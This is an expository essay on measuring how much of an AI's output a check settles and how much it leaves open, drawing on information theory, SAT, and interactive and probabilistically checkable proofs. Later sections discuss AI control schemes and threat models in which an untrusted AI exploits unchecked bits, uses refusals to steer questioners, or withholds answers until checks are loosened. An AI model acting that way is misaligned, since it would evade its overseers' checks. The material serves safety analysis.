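Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a set V of predictors that the reader is able to use. Each predictor f takes a piece of evidence x, or no evidence (written ∅), and returns a probability for every possible value of the thing Y that the reader wants to know. The V-entropy is the average surprisal of the best predictor in the set, and V-information is the amount by which the evidence lowers it:

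$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} E\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X)$$

If V contains every possible predictor, these quantities equal Shannon's. A reader can always ignore the evidence, so V-information is never negative on average. A single message can still have negative pointwise V-information, which *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes as the case where a model would have predicted better without its input. For example, a message that lowers the probability a reader gives to the truth from 1/2 to 1/8 scores −2 bits.

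Suppose someone intercepts a long encrypted order that is equally likely to mean "advance" or "wait". A reader with unlimited computing time can decrypt it, so for that reader the encrypted and decrypted texts each carry one bit about the order. A human reader gets nothing from the encrypted text and one bit from the decrypted text, so decryption creates one bit of usable information for the human.

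Xu and colleagues say that this invalidates the data processing inequality, the theorem that no computation on X can increase its Shannon information about Y. But the theorem is about a reader who can use any predictor, and it remains true of that reader. *Data Checklist* (2024) more accurately says that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The inequality even holds for a limited reader who could do the processing themselves. If, for every predictor in V, V also contains the version that applies the processing first, then giving the reader the processed text cannot improve the best prediction.

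V-information also depends on direction. Multiplying two primes is easy but factoring their product is hard, so for a reader with realistic computing power, the primes carry far more usable information about the product than the product carries about the primes. This asymmetry makes factoring problems hard to solve but easy to check.

The same reasoning explains why it helps when an author shows its work. *Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog post about training AI systems on checkable tasks, considers solutions that come with extra material such as a chain of reasoning, a critique or test cases. Whether a solution is correct depends only on the problem and the solution, so by the data processing inequality the extra material gives a reader with unlimited computing time no further information about correctness. It can still help a limited reader a great deal, since it may contain the results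 of long computations, as a formal proof does for a theorem.

When Y is the answer to a search problem, V-information depends on what the reader has to do. Xu and colleagues' predictors return a probability for every possible answer. For a person faced with 2¹⁰¹³ primes, that could mean scoring any answer somebody proposes, or naming a likely one. If the reader only has to score proposed answers, one predictor is perfect. It gives probability 1 to a number between 1 and √N that divides N, and 0 to all others. Each score takes one division, so the V-entropy of the factor is zero and the author's message carries no V-information. But this predictor doesn't help a reader who has to name a likely answer. Only the requirement to name an answer matches what people mean by knowing it, because a reader who can score answers may only be able to recognise the right one.

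### Probabilities for facts that are already settled

Standard probability theory does not allow a one in 2¹⁰¹³ chance that a given prime divides N. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues proposed in 2016 while working with MIRI, gives such probabilities a foundation. It treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the market price of a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The prices are reasonable if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

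For example, the claim that some very distant digit of π is 7 should trade at about ten cents until someone computes the digit, unless a fast strategy can find a pattern in the digits. The guarantee holds only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is far too slow to use. So logical induction supports giving 83 a probability such as 1/24, but it doesn't show that 1/24 is the right number.

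### The factors of a 2,048-bit number

For N, the product of two primes, counting every prime below √N gave about 1,014 bits. In a standard encryption key both primes have 1,024 bits, which rules out about half of those candidates. A reader who considers the rest equally likely therefore gets about 1,013 bits from the smaller factor.

Factoring N takes much less work than trying 2¹⁰¹³ candidates. The US standards agency NIST rates keys of this kind at 112 bits of security in its *Recommendation for Key Management*, meaning that breaking one takes on average about as long as 2¹¹¹ trial encryptions. A machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need about 80 million years to do that many.

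Treating these 112 bits as the factor's Kt requires two adjustments. First, running time in Kt is measured in machine steps, so if a trial encryption takes about a thousand steps, the logarithm of the running time is about 121. Second, and more importantly, Kt includes the length of the program. Even 125 characters take up 1,000 bits, and nobody could write a fast factoring program that short. The shortest description by Levin's measure would then be the factor itself, at just over 1,024 bits. The lower figure holds only if the reader already has the factoring program, so that it counts as part of the input.

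| Measure | Bits in the smaller factor | What the reader has |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal, with all 1,024-bit primes equally likely | about 1,013 | No way to use N |
| Shortest known hint that allows a fast solution | about 512 | N and Coppersmith's algorithm |
| Kt, given a factoring program | about 112, or 121 in machine steps | N, the best known program and time to run it |
| Plain Kolmogorov complexity | a constant | N and unlimited time |

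The 112-bit figure also depends on the machine. NIST warns that large quantum computers will threaten these keys. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) estimates that a quantum computer of that size could factor N in less than a week. If each of a million qubits, the units of memory in a quantum computer, takes part in one operation per microsecond, a week allows at most 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 59 bits. In 2019 Gidney and Martin Ekerå had estimated eight hours with 20 million qubits. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that the estimated number of qubits had dropped to 100,000 by February 2026 and has since fallen to 10,000. Nobody has yet built such a computer. If someone does, the same factor will carry fewer bits for its owner.

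### Which measure fits "tells the reader something new"

Surprisal fits the phrase best, provided we use the probabilities that the reader could form with the computing time they have. By this measure, the factor of N gives an ordinary reader about 1,013 new bits, which they can check with one division. The factor is therefore a counterexample to "new implies unchecked" for the kind of reader that item 30 is about. The weakness of surprisal is that it also counts noise, such as a page of coin tosses, as new.

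The test that Goldwasser and colleagues use excludes noise, because the reader could have tossed the coins. But it uses polynomial time as a crude standard for feasible computing. Polynomial time describes how the work grows as problems get longer, so it doesn't clearly apply to a single number such as N. A polynomial-time computation can also take centuries. By this test, an author that did such a computation for its reader would be giving no knowledge, even though the reader could never have finished it.

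Kt is a suitable measure of how much searching an output has saved its reader. It handles outputs that only save labour, which surprisal counts as new or old depending on whether we assume the reader has done the work. But Kt counts time logarithmically, so large savings look small. Suppose a clerk works at one step per second. A four-hour job takes 14,400 steps, or 13.8 bits, and a four-minute job takes 240 steps, or 7.9 bits. Sparing the clerk the longer job saves 60 times as much work but scores only about six bits more.

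Logical depth avoids this by measuring computing time, roughly the time a near-shortest program needs to produce an output. Charles Bennett proposed it and advocates it as a measure of complexity in a 1994 text. Szabo (1994) argues in *Measuring Complexity* that it comes closer to measuring value than counting bits does. A hot gas and the DNA of a condor both take a very large number of bits to describe, but the gas is shallow because almost no computation went into it. The factor of N is very deep for a reader who has N, unless a fast factoring method exists. Depth can also mislead, since the result of a trillion pointless additions is deep.

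Even if we count labour-saving outputs as new, as Kt and logical depth allow, they weaken the pessimistic argument because many of them are easy to check. A user can compare a retyped table with the original line by line in much less time than it took to type.

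## Counting what a check settles and what it leaves open

Only one number is the smaller prime factor of 8,051, but most requests have more than one acceptable answer. Thousands of different programs sort a list correctly, and many wedding seating plans keep two feuding guests apart. When several outputs would pass, a check confirms that the author sent one of them but doesn't show why the author picked that one. An output's surprisal can be split the same way, into a part that the check settles and a part that it leaves to the author.

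### Splitting the surprisal

Suppose the reader starts with N equally likely candidates, and S of them would pass the check. Reading the output picks out one candidate from N, which takes log₂ N bits. Learning only that the output passes would narrow the N candidates to S, which takes log₂(N/S) bits. Picking out one of those S then takes another log₂ S bits. So

$$\log_2 N = \log_2 \frac{N}{S} + \log_2 S$$

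The new bits in an output equal the checked bits plus the unchecked bits. If 8 of 64 candidates pass the check, the output carries 6 bits, of which the check settles 3 and leaves 3 open.

A check can settle more than one bit even though its result is only a pass or a fail. A yes/no result carries at most one bit on average, but a rare result carries far more than a common one. If S of N candidates pass, one picked blindly passes with probability S/N, so its passing has a surprisal of log₂(N/S) bits. If the author is reliable, the reader expects a pass and learns little about the author from seeing one. But the pass still rules out the N − S candidates that fail, whether or not the author is honest, which is the reason to count bits this way.

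Candidates are seldom equally likely. Let p(x) be the probability that the reader gives to candidate x before running the check, and let p(A) be the total probability of the set A of acceptable answers. For any x in A, p(x) = p(A) × p(x | A), and taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 p(x) = -\log_2 p(A) \;-\; \log_2 p(x \mid A)$$

Suppose a traveller asks for a hotel under €100 in a town with four hotels. The traveller expects the assistant to suggest the Astoria with probability 1/2, the Bellevue with 1/4, and the Central and the Dock with 1/8 each. Only the Bellevue and the Central cost less than €100, so p(A) is 3/8 and looking up the price settles 1.4 bits. If the assistant suggests the Bellevue, the surprisal is 2 bits and 0.6 bits remain unchecked. If it suggests the Central, the surprisal is 3 bits and 1.6 bits remain unchecked. The less expected an acceptable answer is, the more unchecked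 bits it carries. But the traveller's expectations do not limit what the assistant can send, so log₂ S is the better measure of the assistant's freedom to choose. Here it is one bit, because two hotels are acceptable.

### The same formula under other names

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky used log₂(N/S) to measure a different quantity, how strongly a mind or any other process pushes the world towards outcomes it prefers. He counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the number of possible outcomes and takes minus the base-2 logarithm. Reaching the second-best of eight outcomes is worth log₂(8/2), or 2 bits. For someone who cares only whether an output passes, all S passing outputs are equally good, and the optimization power of each is log₂(N/S).

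In 2007, Robert Hazen, Jack Szostak and two colleagues used the same formula in biology to define functional information, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the fraction of all possible sequences that perform a function at least as well as a given standard. If one random RNA molecule in 10¹¹ binds a certain target, the functional information for binding that target is about 36.5 bits.

All three quantities depend on what one counts as a possibility. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with a default probability, the chance of an outcome at least this good if nobody acts. One commenter objects that finding the right default distribution is the whole problem, since getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complains that his measure mostly reflects the size of the problem space.

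They have a point, and padding shows why. Suppose the author must send the smaller factor of 8,051 followed by 20 spare binary digits.

| Format of the output | N | S | Checked bits | Unchecked bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prime alone | 24 | 1 | 4.6 | 0 |
| The prime and 20 digits that the check ignores | 24 × 2²⁰ | 2²⁰ | 4.6 | 20 |
| The prime and 20 digits that must all be zero | 24 × 2²⁰ | 1 | 24.6 | 0 |

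The check in the bottom row settles 20 more bits than the one in the top row, but the reader learns nothing more about 8,051. Anyone can inflate the checked bits by adding candidates that the check will reject. This does not change S, so the unchecked bits are the safer number to quote, and statements such as "three quarters of the output is checked" mean very little. Unchecked bits can also be padding, as in the middle row, where deleting the 20 spare digits before using the answer brings S back to 1.

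### Problems with one acceptable answer

When S = 1, log₂ S is zero, so the check settles every bit. This holds for the factor of 8,051 and for the 1,013 bits in the factor of a 2,048-bit encryption key.

Even here, a careless format can let bits through. If the reader accepts either "83 × 97" or "97 × 83", the author's choice of order can carry one bit. A product of ten different primes has 3,628,800 possible orders, or 21.8 bits, which is enough to encode a four-letter word. The reader can remove all of these bits by sorting the factors from smallest to largest. More generally, any tidying the reader does without the author's help lowers S.

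Passing a check doesn't show how many other answers would also pass. For factoring, a theorem guarantees that there is only one answer. For a Sudoku, the reader relies on the puzzle's setter to ensure there is only one. A grid with 30 digits filled in has 51 blanks, which can be filled in 9⁵¹ ways, so specifying one of them takes about 162 bits. Checking the rows, columns and boxes settles all 162 bits only if the puzzle has one solution. If the setter left out a digit by mistake, several grids might pass, and a correct solution wouldn't show that there were others.

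### A formula with about eight million solutions

We can calculate S for the satisfiability problem (SAT), which can have many answers. A 3-SAT formula contains variables that can be true or false, and clauses such as "x₃ or not x₁₇ or x₅₈". An assignment gives every variable a value and solves the formula if it makes every clause true. Many problems in scheduling and chip design can be written in this form.

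A formula with 100 variables and 400 random three-part clauses has 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments, so a reader who considers them equally likely gets 100 bits from being told one. A random assignment makes a clause false only if all three parts are false, which happens with probability 1/8. It satisfies all 400 clauses with probability (7/8)⁴⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁷⁷. The expected number of solutions is therefore 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻⁷⁷ = 2²³, roughly eight million. Checking an assignment takes at most 1,200 look-ups and settles about 77 bits, or log₂(8/7) ≈ 0.19 of a bit per clause, which leaves about 23 bits open.

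The expected number of solutions is an average over formulas, and most formulas have fewer. Suppose nine formulas have 1,000 solutions each and a tenth has a million. The average is 100,900 solutions, or 16.6 bits, but a typical formula has 1,000, or about 10 bits. Random 3-SAT formulas are uneven in this way because some happen to contain many variables that appear mostly without "not", which gives them far more solutions than the rest. The average falls to one solution at 519 clauses, but experiments show that large formulas almost never have a solution beyond about 4.3 clauses per variable, which is 430 clauses here.

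*Algorithmic barriers from phase transitions* (2008) reports a proof that the number of solutions does not cluster around its expected value, though the gap shrinks quickly as clauses get longer. The logarithm of that number, which gives the unchecked bits, is more predictable. In *On the concentration of the number of solutions of random satisfiability formulas*, Abbe and Montanari (2010) proved that for 3-SAT with fewer than one clause per variable, the number of unchecked bits per variable approaches a single typical value as formulas grow, except possibly at some special densities. They conjecture that this holds up to the threshold.

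For denser formulas, statistical physics provides estimates, not proofs. *Statistical mechanics methods and phase transitions in optimization problems* gives a typical count of about e^(0.1n) solutions for n variables at 4.2 clauses per variable. With 100 variables and 420 clauses, that is about 22,000 solutions, or 14 bits, compared with 19 bits for the average count. The 0.1 is rounded, so the gap could be a few bits larger or smaller. A typical formula with 400 clauses should likewise have somewhat fewer than 23 unchecked bits.

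If an answer has 23 unchecked bits, its author can pick from about eight million complete assignments, any two of which may differ in one variable or in fifty. The bits don't correspond to particular variables, so the author can't necessarily set 23 variables at will and fill in the rest.

### Asking only questions with one right answer

*Super intelligent AIs that don't require alignment*, a 2021 post on LessWrong, proposes to avoid unchecked bits altogether. It argues that an AI system can act on its own values only if it has some freedom in how it responds, so people should ask a superintelligence only questions that have one right answer, and only when they can tell if it is lying.

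The post's simplest design is an oracle for theorems. The AI sends a proof or a disproof to a checking program, which discards it and shows people one of three results: proved, disproved or gave up. No statement in a consistent theory has both a proof and a disproof, so the AI can only choose whether to give up. The post proposes shutting down any AI that gives up more than 1% of the time and says this leaves very little slack, but the slack adds up over many questions. Over 1,000 questions, an AI that could answer them all can choose which ten to decline in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways, or about 78 bits.

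The post calls this oracle far too inefficient, since each run of a superhuman system yields at most one bit. It therefore turns to problems where the AI returns a full solution that a computer can check quickly, such as factoring. The ideal problem for its purpose would have only one solution, and all other problems of this kind would translate into it, as they do into SAT. The post says that no such problem is known. There is strong evidence that none exists. Lane Hemaspaandra and three colleagues proved in 1996 that if there were a quickly checkable way of singling out one solution for every solvable formula, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. The hierarchy is a tower of complexity classes above NP, and most theorists believe that its levels are all different.

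One commenter objects that most useful problems have several solutions, and that the more the AI knows, the better it can pick one that exploits its users. The post concedes the main point with the example of a program that comes with a proof that it sorts lists, but that also starts a nuclear war.

As a fallback, the post suggests scrambling the question. People would translate their problem into one about matching two networks, randomly relabel the nodes of both, and undo the relabelling in the AI's answer. This doesn't reduce S, because the AI still chooses among all the solutions, but it cannot tell what each choice will mean once unscrambled. The post admits that a superintelligence might recognize a familiar pattern in the network, such as an encoded copy of Wikipedia, and use it to work out the scrambling.

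### Recovering a full solution from yes/no answers

The theorem oracle gives one bit per answer, but the answers to enough well-chosen questions make up a full solution. *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi*, a LessWrong post replying to Yudkowsky's list, describes how. For the 100-variable formula, the reader first asks whether there is a solution in which x₁ is true, then sets x₁ to true if there is and false if not. The reader next asks whether there is a solution with that value of x₁ in which x₂ is true, and so on for each variable. After 100 questions, the reader has a complete solution.

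Each question has one true answer, so the author cannot influence the result. The reader always gets the solution that comes first when true sorts before false. It has 100 bits, the same as a solution sent all at once, but none of the 23 free bits.

The difficulty is checking the answers. The author can prove a yes by giving the checking program a solution with x₁ true. A no means that none of the 2⁹⁹ assignments with x₁ true is a solution, and nobody knows a general way to prove that in a short text. Asking for the first solution in a fixed order has the same problem, because the author would have to show that no earlier one exists. Answers about factoring are easy to check, because the complete factorization proves that there are no other factors.

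Interactive proofs offer a way out for SAT. Carsten Lund and three colleagues found one in 1990 that lets an author prove exactly how many solutions a formula has. A no is the claim that there are zero. It works as follows:

1. Both sides turn the formula into a polynomial, writing 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause "x₃ or not x₁₇ or x₅₈" becomes 1 − (1 − x₃) × x₁₇ × (1 − x₅₈), which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The product of all 400 such terms is 1 for a solution and 0 otherwise, so adding it up over all assignments counts the solutions. They do all arithmetic modulo a prime larger than 2¹⁰⁰.
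2. The author states the total. The author also sends the polynomial in x₁ alone that results from adding up over all the other variables.
3. The reader checks that its values at x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 add up to the stated total. The reader then replaces x₁ with a random number, and the polynomial's value there becomes the next total for the author to justify.
4. They do the same for x₂, x₃ and so on. After 100 rounds every variable has a random value, and the reader calculates the product of the 400 terms once and compares.

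An author who states a false total has to send a false polynomial in the first round. It can agree with the true one at only a few points, so the two almost certainly differ at the reader's random number, and the author then has another false total to defend. The probability that a false total passes every round is below 2⁻⁸⁹. The reader can also use the same exchange to learn S, and therefore how many bits a check leaves open. Without the author's help, calculating S would generally be infeasible. Abbe and Montanari note that counting solutions is hard even for formulas with two variables per clause, where finding one is easy.

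The reader has little to compute, but an author who did the sums directly would have to go through 2⁹⁹ assignments. *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* leaves open how much extra work such proofs would take and warns that the method might be useless if they take too much.

In *Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2017), Shafi Goldwasser, Ofer Grossman and Dhiraj Holden study the general problem of finding exchanges in which even a malicious author can get the reader to accept only one canonical solution. *Doubly-Efficient Pseudo-Deterministic Proofs* (2019) does this for problems that can be solved in polynomial time. The author does a feasible amount of work, and the reader does much less than it would take to solve the problem.

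The author can still refuse to answer, and *pivotal acts using an unaligned agi* considers this a potentially fatal obstacle because an AI could use refusals to steer people towards other questions. The number of bits this gives the author depends on the reader's rules. If the reader stops at the first refusal and keeps what they have so far, the author can choose among 101 outcomes, which is 6.7 bits. If the reader throws everything away after a refusal, the only outcomes are a fixed solution or nothing, so the author has one bit. The post also notes that response time could carry a signal, which the reader can prevent by always waiting the same amount of time.

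### Letting the reader's coin tosses choose

In 1986, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani found a more efficient way to reduce S. The reader tosses a coin for each variable to decide whether it belongs to a group, then one more coin to decide whether the number of true variables in the group must be even or odd. The answer must also satisfy this parity constraint.

Each solution meets the constraint with probability 1/2, so the constraint halves S on average. The results for any two solutions are also independent, because the solutions differ on at least one variable and the coin toss for that variable determines whether their parities match. With k constraints, about S/2ᵏ solutions should remain, and the check settles about k more bits.

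Suppose the acceptable answers are the eight strings of three binary digits. Requiring the first and third digits to add up to an odd number leaves 001, 011, 100 and 110. Also requiring the second digit to be 0 leaves 001 and 100. If the third constraint is that the first digit is 1, only 100 remains. If the third constraint is instead that all three digits add up to an even number, nothing remains.

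For the formula with 2²³ solutions, 24 constraints leave half a solution on average. Each solution survives with probability 2⁻²⁴, and when it does, the chance that another also survives is at most 1/2. So it is the only survivor with probability at least 2⁻²⁵. Summing over all 2²³ solutions gives a chance of at least 1/4 that exactly one remains. If the author finds no answer, the reader can repeat the procedure with new coin flips.

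*How to safely use an optimizer*, another LessWrong post, applies the same idea to an untrusted AI, with random hash functions instead of parities. It assumes that harmful answers are a tiny share of the acceptable ones and keeps a random fraction 1/m of all outputs. The example has eight million solutions and 16 constraints, which make m equal to 65,536. About 128 solutions survive, which leaves 7 unchecked bits, and the chance that none survives is at most 1 in 128. If 100 of the eight million solutions are harmful, the chance that any of them survives is at most 0.15%.

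Random constraints therefore protect the reader in a way that a fixed order doesn't. If the first solution in the fixed order is harmful, the reader gets it every time. When random constraints leave only one solution, it is close to a random draw from all the acceptable ones, so its chance of being harmful is about the share of acceptable solutions that are harmful. If that share is large, random constraints don't help.

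The reader has to pick a number of constraints without knowing S. If the author returns nothing, the reader may want to drop a few constraints and try again. The post warns that a deceptive AI could withhold its answers until the reader has dropped enough constraints to allow a harmful answer. It suggests comparing several AI systems, but grants that they might all adopt the same strategy. If the author finds an answer under 20 new random constraints, that is good evidence that S is not far below 2²⁰, but failing to find one shows nothing. The constraints also make the search harder, since each one involves about 50 variables.

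### Novel to the AI or novel to the reader

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives a different reason to expect checking to lag behind. It models a task as E separate decisions. The human specifies what they want, checks the output, corrects errors and divides up the work, and the effort for each of these grows in proportion to E. Liang concludes that better AI lowers the human effort per decision, but a task with twice as many decisions still takes twice the effort unless the AI can handle the whole task alone.

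In Liang's model, a decision is novel if the AI cannot predict what the human wants. The pessimistic argument uses novelty in nearly the opposite sense, to mean what the reader does not know. Someone who asks for the factor of a 2,048-bit number has said exactly what they want, so the task has no novelty by Liang's measure, yet the reader gets about 1,013 new bits. A host who dictates a seating plan guest by guest tells the AI a great deal it could not have predicted, but learns almost nothing from the finished plan. So even if Liang is right about effort, it does not follow that new information is uncheckable.

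Liang acknowledges that his model assumes the proportionality, so his simulations cannot test it. In the run with high novelty, 80% of decisions are novel and take 1 unit each, checking takes 0.05 units per decision, and the AI makes 0.57 errors per decision that take 2 units each to correct. That adds up to 1.99 units per decision at any length, and the simulation gives 1.990.

Liang assumes that meaningful verification requires inspecting at least a fixed share of the output. He concedes that this fails where a machine can do the checking, as with formal proofs and code that comes with tests, because the human's effort need not grow with the output. He replies that the human must still specify the output, since a person who can tell a right output from a wrong one may have no idea what the right one is. That is true for a reader working alone, and it is why factoring is hard. But if the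 author can search for the answer, the reader only needs to supply a check. The specification also doesn't have to grow with the answer. For example, Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and its proof fills more than a hundred pages.

Liang is more persuasive about preferences that people discover only when they see a proposal. His example is a request to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year. The user may realize only later that they would reject an app that is legally doubtful or that collapses after six months. The check omits these conditions, so S is larger than the user would like. Adding a preference that half of the acceptable answers meet removes one unchecked bit, so narrowing S answers to one takes log₂ S such preferences. Choosing among the acceptable answers by coin toss also removes the author's freedom, with less effort, but the chosen answer suits the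 user no better than a typical acceptable one.

### Proofs that a reader can spot-check

Liang's assumption about inspection is false even for a machine. A reader can check some very long outputs by reading a fixed number of bits, regardless of length.

Ordinary outputs do not allow this. If an assignment satisfies 399 of the 400 clauses, a reader who tests one clause at random will miss the error 399 times in 400. But the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved in 1992, provides a way to spread errors out. In one version of the theorem, a computer can quickly turn any 3-SAT formula into a longer one that has a solution if the original does. If the original has none, every assignment to the new formula makes at least some fixed share of its clauses false.

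The author writes down a solution to the new formula, and the reader picks clauses at random and looks up three values for each. If the fixed share is 1%, checking 1,400 random clauses misses a false claim only about once in a million times. That means reading 4,200 values, whether the formula has a million clauses or a trillion. Johan Håstad later designed proofs in which reading three bits exposes a false claim almost half the time, with a tiny chance of rejecting a true one, so reading about 60 bits gives the same confidence. The method also works for mathematics, because whether a theorem has a formal proof of a given length can be expressed as a SAT formula.

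The author has to fix the whole text before learning which positions the reader will look at, because otherwise the author could make up suitable values on the spot. The reader still has to know the problem, so it still has to be specified. Reading 60 bits convinces the reader that a solution exists but doesn't reduce the number of solutions. A reader who wants to use one still has to get it from the author, who can choose any of the eight million.

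## Allowing for checks that pass bad answers

So far we have assumed that an output passes a check only if it does what the reader wanted, but real checks can pass bad outputs. For example, a reader who divides 8,051 by 79 should get a remainder of 72, but could slip, get zero, and wrongly accept 79 as a factor. The false-pass rate is the probability that a bad output passes the check.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the value of a pass. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the output is good divided by the probability that it is bad:

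$$\frac{P(\text{good} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{bad} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{bad})}$$

The denominator of the last fraction is the false-pass rate f, and the numerator is at most 1, so a pass multiplies the odds by at most 1/f. One pass adds at most log₂(1/f) bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds.

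Suppose the author picks one of the 24 candidate primes at random, and the reader's check passes a wrong factor one time in 100. The odds that the pick is right start at 1 to 23. A pass raises them to 100 to 23, or an 81% chance. If the check also rejects half of all right factors, a pass gives one bit less evidence.

### One good plan in ten billion

Now suppose that one plan in 10¹⁰ is good and that the reader draws a plan blindly. The reader needs log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33, bits of evidence to reach even odds that the plan is good. If the check passes one bad plan in a million, a pass supplies only about 20 bits. Out of 10¹⁰ plans, we should expect the one good plan to pass along with about 10,000 bad ones, so the odds that a passing plan is good are only about 1 to 10,000. To be 99% sure, the reader would need a check that passes only one bad plan in 10¹², which would supply about 40 bits.

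A perfect check would narrow the 10¹⁰ plans to one and leave no unchecked bits. This check leaves about 10,001 plans, or 13.3 unchecked bits. With a perfect check, any unchecked bits would only concern which good answer the author sent, but here they also cover whether the answer is good.

The starting odds matter as much as the check. Odds of one in 10¹⁰ are right for a plan drawn at random, but authors don't usually choose plans that way. If the reader has good reason to think the author sends a good plan half the time, a plan that passes the same 20-bit check has only about a one in a million chance of being bad.

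The same limit applies to checking a factor of a 2,048-bit key. Division settles all 1,013 bits if the computer divides correctly. If it falsely reports a remainder of zero once in 10¹⁵ divisions, a pass gives at most 50 bits of evidence. If the author had picked a 1,024-bit prime at random, a pass would be far more likely to come from a computer error than from a lucky guess. But even a reader who gave the author only a one in a million chance of having the true factor would, after a pass, have odds of a billion to one that the factor was correct.

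### Seven bits against 33

In early 2022, LessWrong users argued over almost exactly these numbers under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictional dialogue about an honest AI system that only writes plans. If people ask it how to cure cancer, most plans that would work involve gaining resources and power, and most ways of doing that are hostile to human values, which take many bits to specify. An optimistic researcher might propose reading the plans and discarding the harmful ones. The dialogue's reply is that the researcher may not recognize a harmful plan, and would have to read a great many before reaching a good one.

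jsteinhardt, in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, a page that collects the user's side of the argument and some of the answers, asked why it matters whether 1% of plans are good or only 0.00000001%. In bits, that is 7 against 33, which jsteinhardt did not consider a clear qualitative difference. Anyone who can tell good plans from bad ones can connect that judgment to an optimizer, a program that searches for whatever scores best.

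Another user, habryka, could not see how to do this when judging one plan takes ten hours of thinking about its consequences. jsteinhardt suggested training a neural network to imitate the judge's verdicts, and then training the AI system to produce plans that the network approves. habryka replied that it would take 10⁸ plans to expect one approval, and that judging them at ten hours each would take about 100,000 years. The arithmetic is right for 10⁸ plans, but 0.00000001% is one in 10¹⁰, so the judging would take about 11 million years.

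jsteinhardt answered that the judge can also compare bad plans with each other. AI systems have learned to do a backflip from people who said which of two attempts looked more like one, long before any attempt succeeded. The judge can also mark which part of a plan is bad. This changes the arithmetic a lot. Choosing the better of two plans gives at most one bit, so 33 bits take at least 33 comparisons, or 330 hours of work. That is a minimum, because it assumes that every comparison halves the remaining possibilities. habryka doubted that ranking plans would yield 33 bits in any reasonable time.

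jsteinhardt also conceded that 33 bits was far too optimistic, and gave a 50% confidence interval of 1,000 to 100,000 bits for what is really needed. At one bit per comparison and ten hours each, that would take one person between 5 and 500 years of full-time work. jsteinhardt still thought it unlikely that people could get 100 bits and then hit a fundamental obstacle, as opposed to one of engineering or cost.

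These bits guide the search for a good plan, and they come from many judgments. The evidence that a single pass gives about a single plan is a separate quantity. It can never be close to 1,000 bits, since that would need a false-pass rate of about 10⁻³⁰¹. habryka's main objection is about finding solutions. One of habryka's examples is reversing a hash function, which scrambles data in a way that is easy to compute but infeasible to undo. A judge can check a proposed solution instantly, but that doesn't help the optimizer find one. The example is a good reason to doubt that training can solve every checkable problem.

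JBlack, a third user, pointed out that any test for harm will sometimes pass a harmful plan. Suppose it passes one harmful plan in a million. If there are 100 bad plans for each good one, about 10,000 good plans will pass for every bad one. If there are 10⁵⁰ bad plans for each good one, 10⁴⁴ bad plans will pass for every good one. So 7 and 33 bits do differ qualitatively for a reader whose check is worth 20 bits, because the check is more than sufficient for 7 bits but far too weak on its own for 33.

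jsteinhardt accepted that a test that wrongly passes one plan in 128 gives at most 7 bits, but said that in practice people get many more by double-checking and combining sources of information. JBlack answered that such checks are not independent.

### Checks that share blind spots

Both are right, under different assumptions. If two checks err independently on bad outputs, their false-pass rates multiply and their bits add. Two 7-bit checks give 14 bits and five give 35, so a plan drawn from the 10¹⁰ that passes all five is more likely good than bad.

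Repeating a check does not make its errors independent. If a reader miscopies 8,051 as 8,058 and tests whether 79 is a factor, the division will come out exact every time, because 79 × 102 = 8,058. Someone else who starts from the original number would notice the error.

Even a small overlap between checks limits the total bits they can give. Suppose each check passes one bad output in 128, and a tenth of the bad outputs that pass one check also pass all the others. One check gives 7 bits and two give 10.2, but adding more never raises the total above 10.3. The second check should therefore differ from the first as much as possible, even if that makes it somewhat weaker.

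Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, derives a general version of this limit for AI systems that criticize each other's claims. Let α be the share of claims that are wrong, and c the share of wrong claims that lie in a blind spot common to all the critics. Each of m critics catches any other wrong claim with probability s, independently of the rest. If someone repairs or discards every wrong claim that a critic flags, the share of claims that are still wrong is

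$$\alpha_{\text{out}} = \alpha \left[\, c + (1 - c)(1 - s)^m \,\right]$$

The expression in brackets is the false-pass rate of all the critics together. It never falls below c, so a pass never gives more than log₂(1/c) bits. With α = 10%, c = 5% and s = 50%, one critic reduces the wrong claims from 10% to 5.3%, and five reduce them to 0.8%. An unlimited number of critics still leaves 0.5%, and the evidence from a pass never exceeds about 4.3 bits. Gutiérrez concludes, as the formula implies, that going further requires something new, such as other evidence, tools, human expertise or formal checks.

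Extra critics can make a pass less informative, because critics also flag correct claims. Suppose each critic flags 5% of correct claims, independently of the others, and the reader accepts only claims that no critic flags. With the numbers above, a pass gives about 3.6 bits with eight critics but 2.8 with twenty. With twenty critics, almost two thirds of the correct claims fail, while the wrong claims in the blind spot pass as often as before.

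The rest of the paper models a network of people and large language models (LLMs, the AI systems behind chatbots) that correct each other's statements. True statements become false at a rate a and false ones become true at a rate b, so the share of false statements settles at a/(a + b). In Gutiérrez's example, a network on its own has a = 0.075 and b = 0.05, which leaves 60% of its statements false. Each partner network that looks for errors adds 0.19 to b. One partner cuts the false share to about 24%, and eight partners cut it below 5%. Gutiérrez chose these values as illustrations and did not fit them to data.

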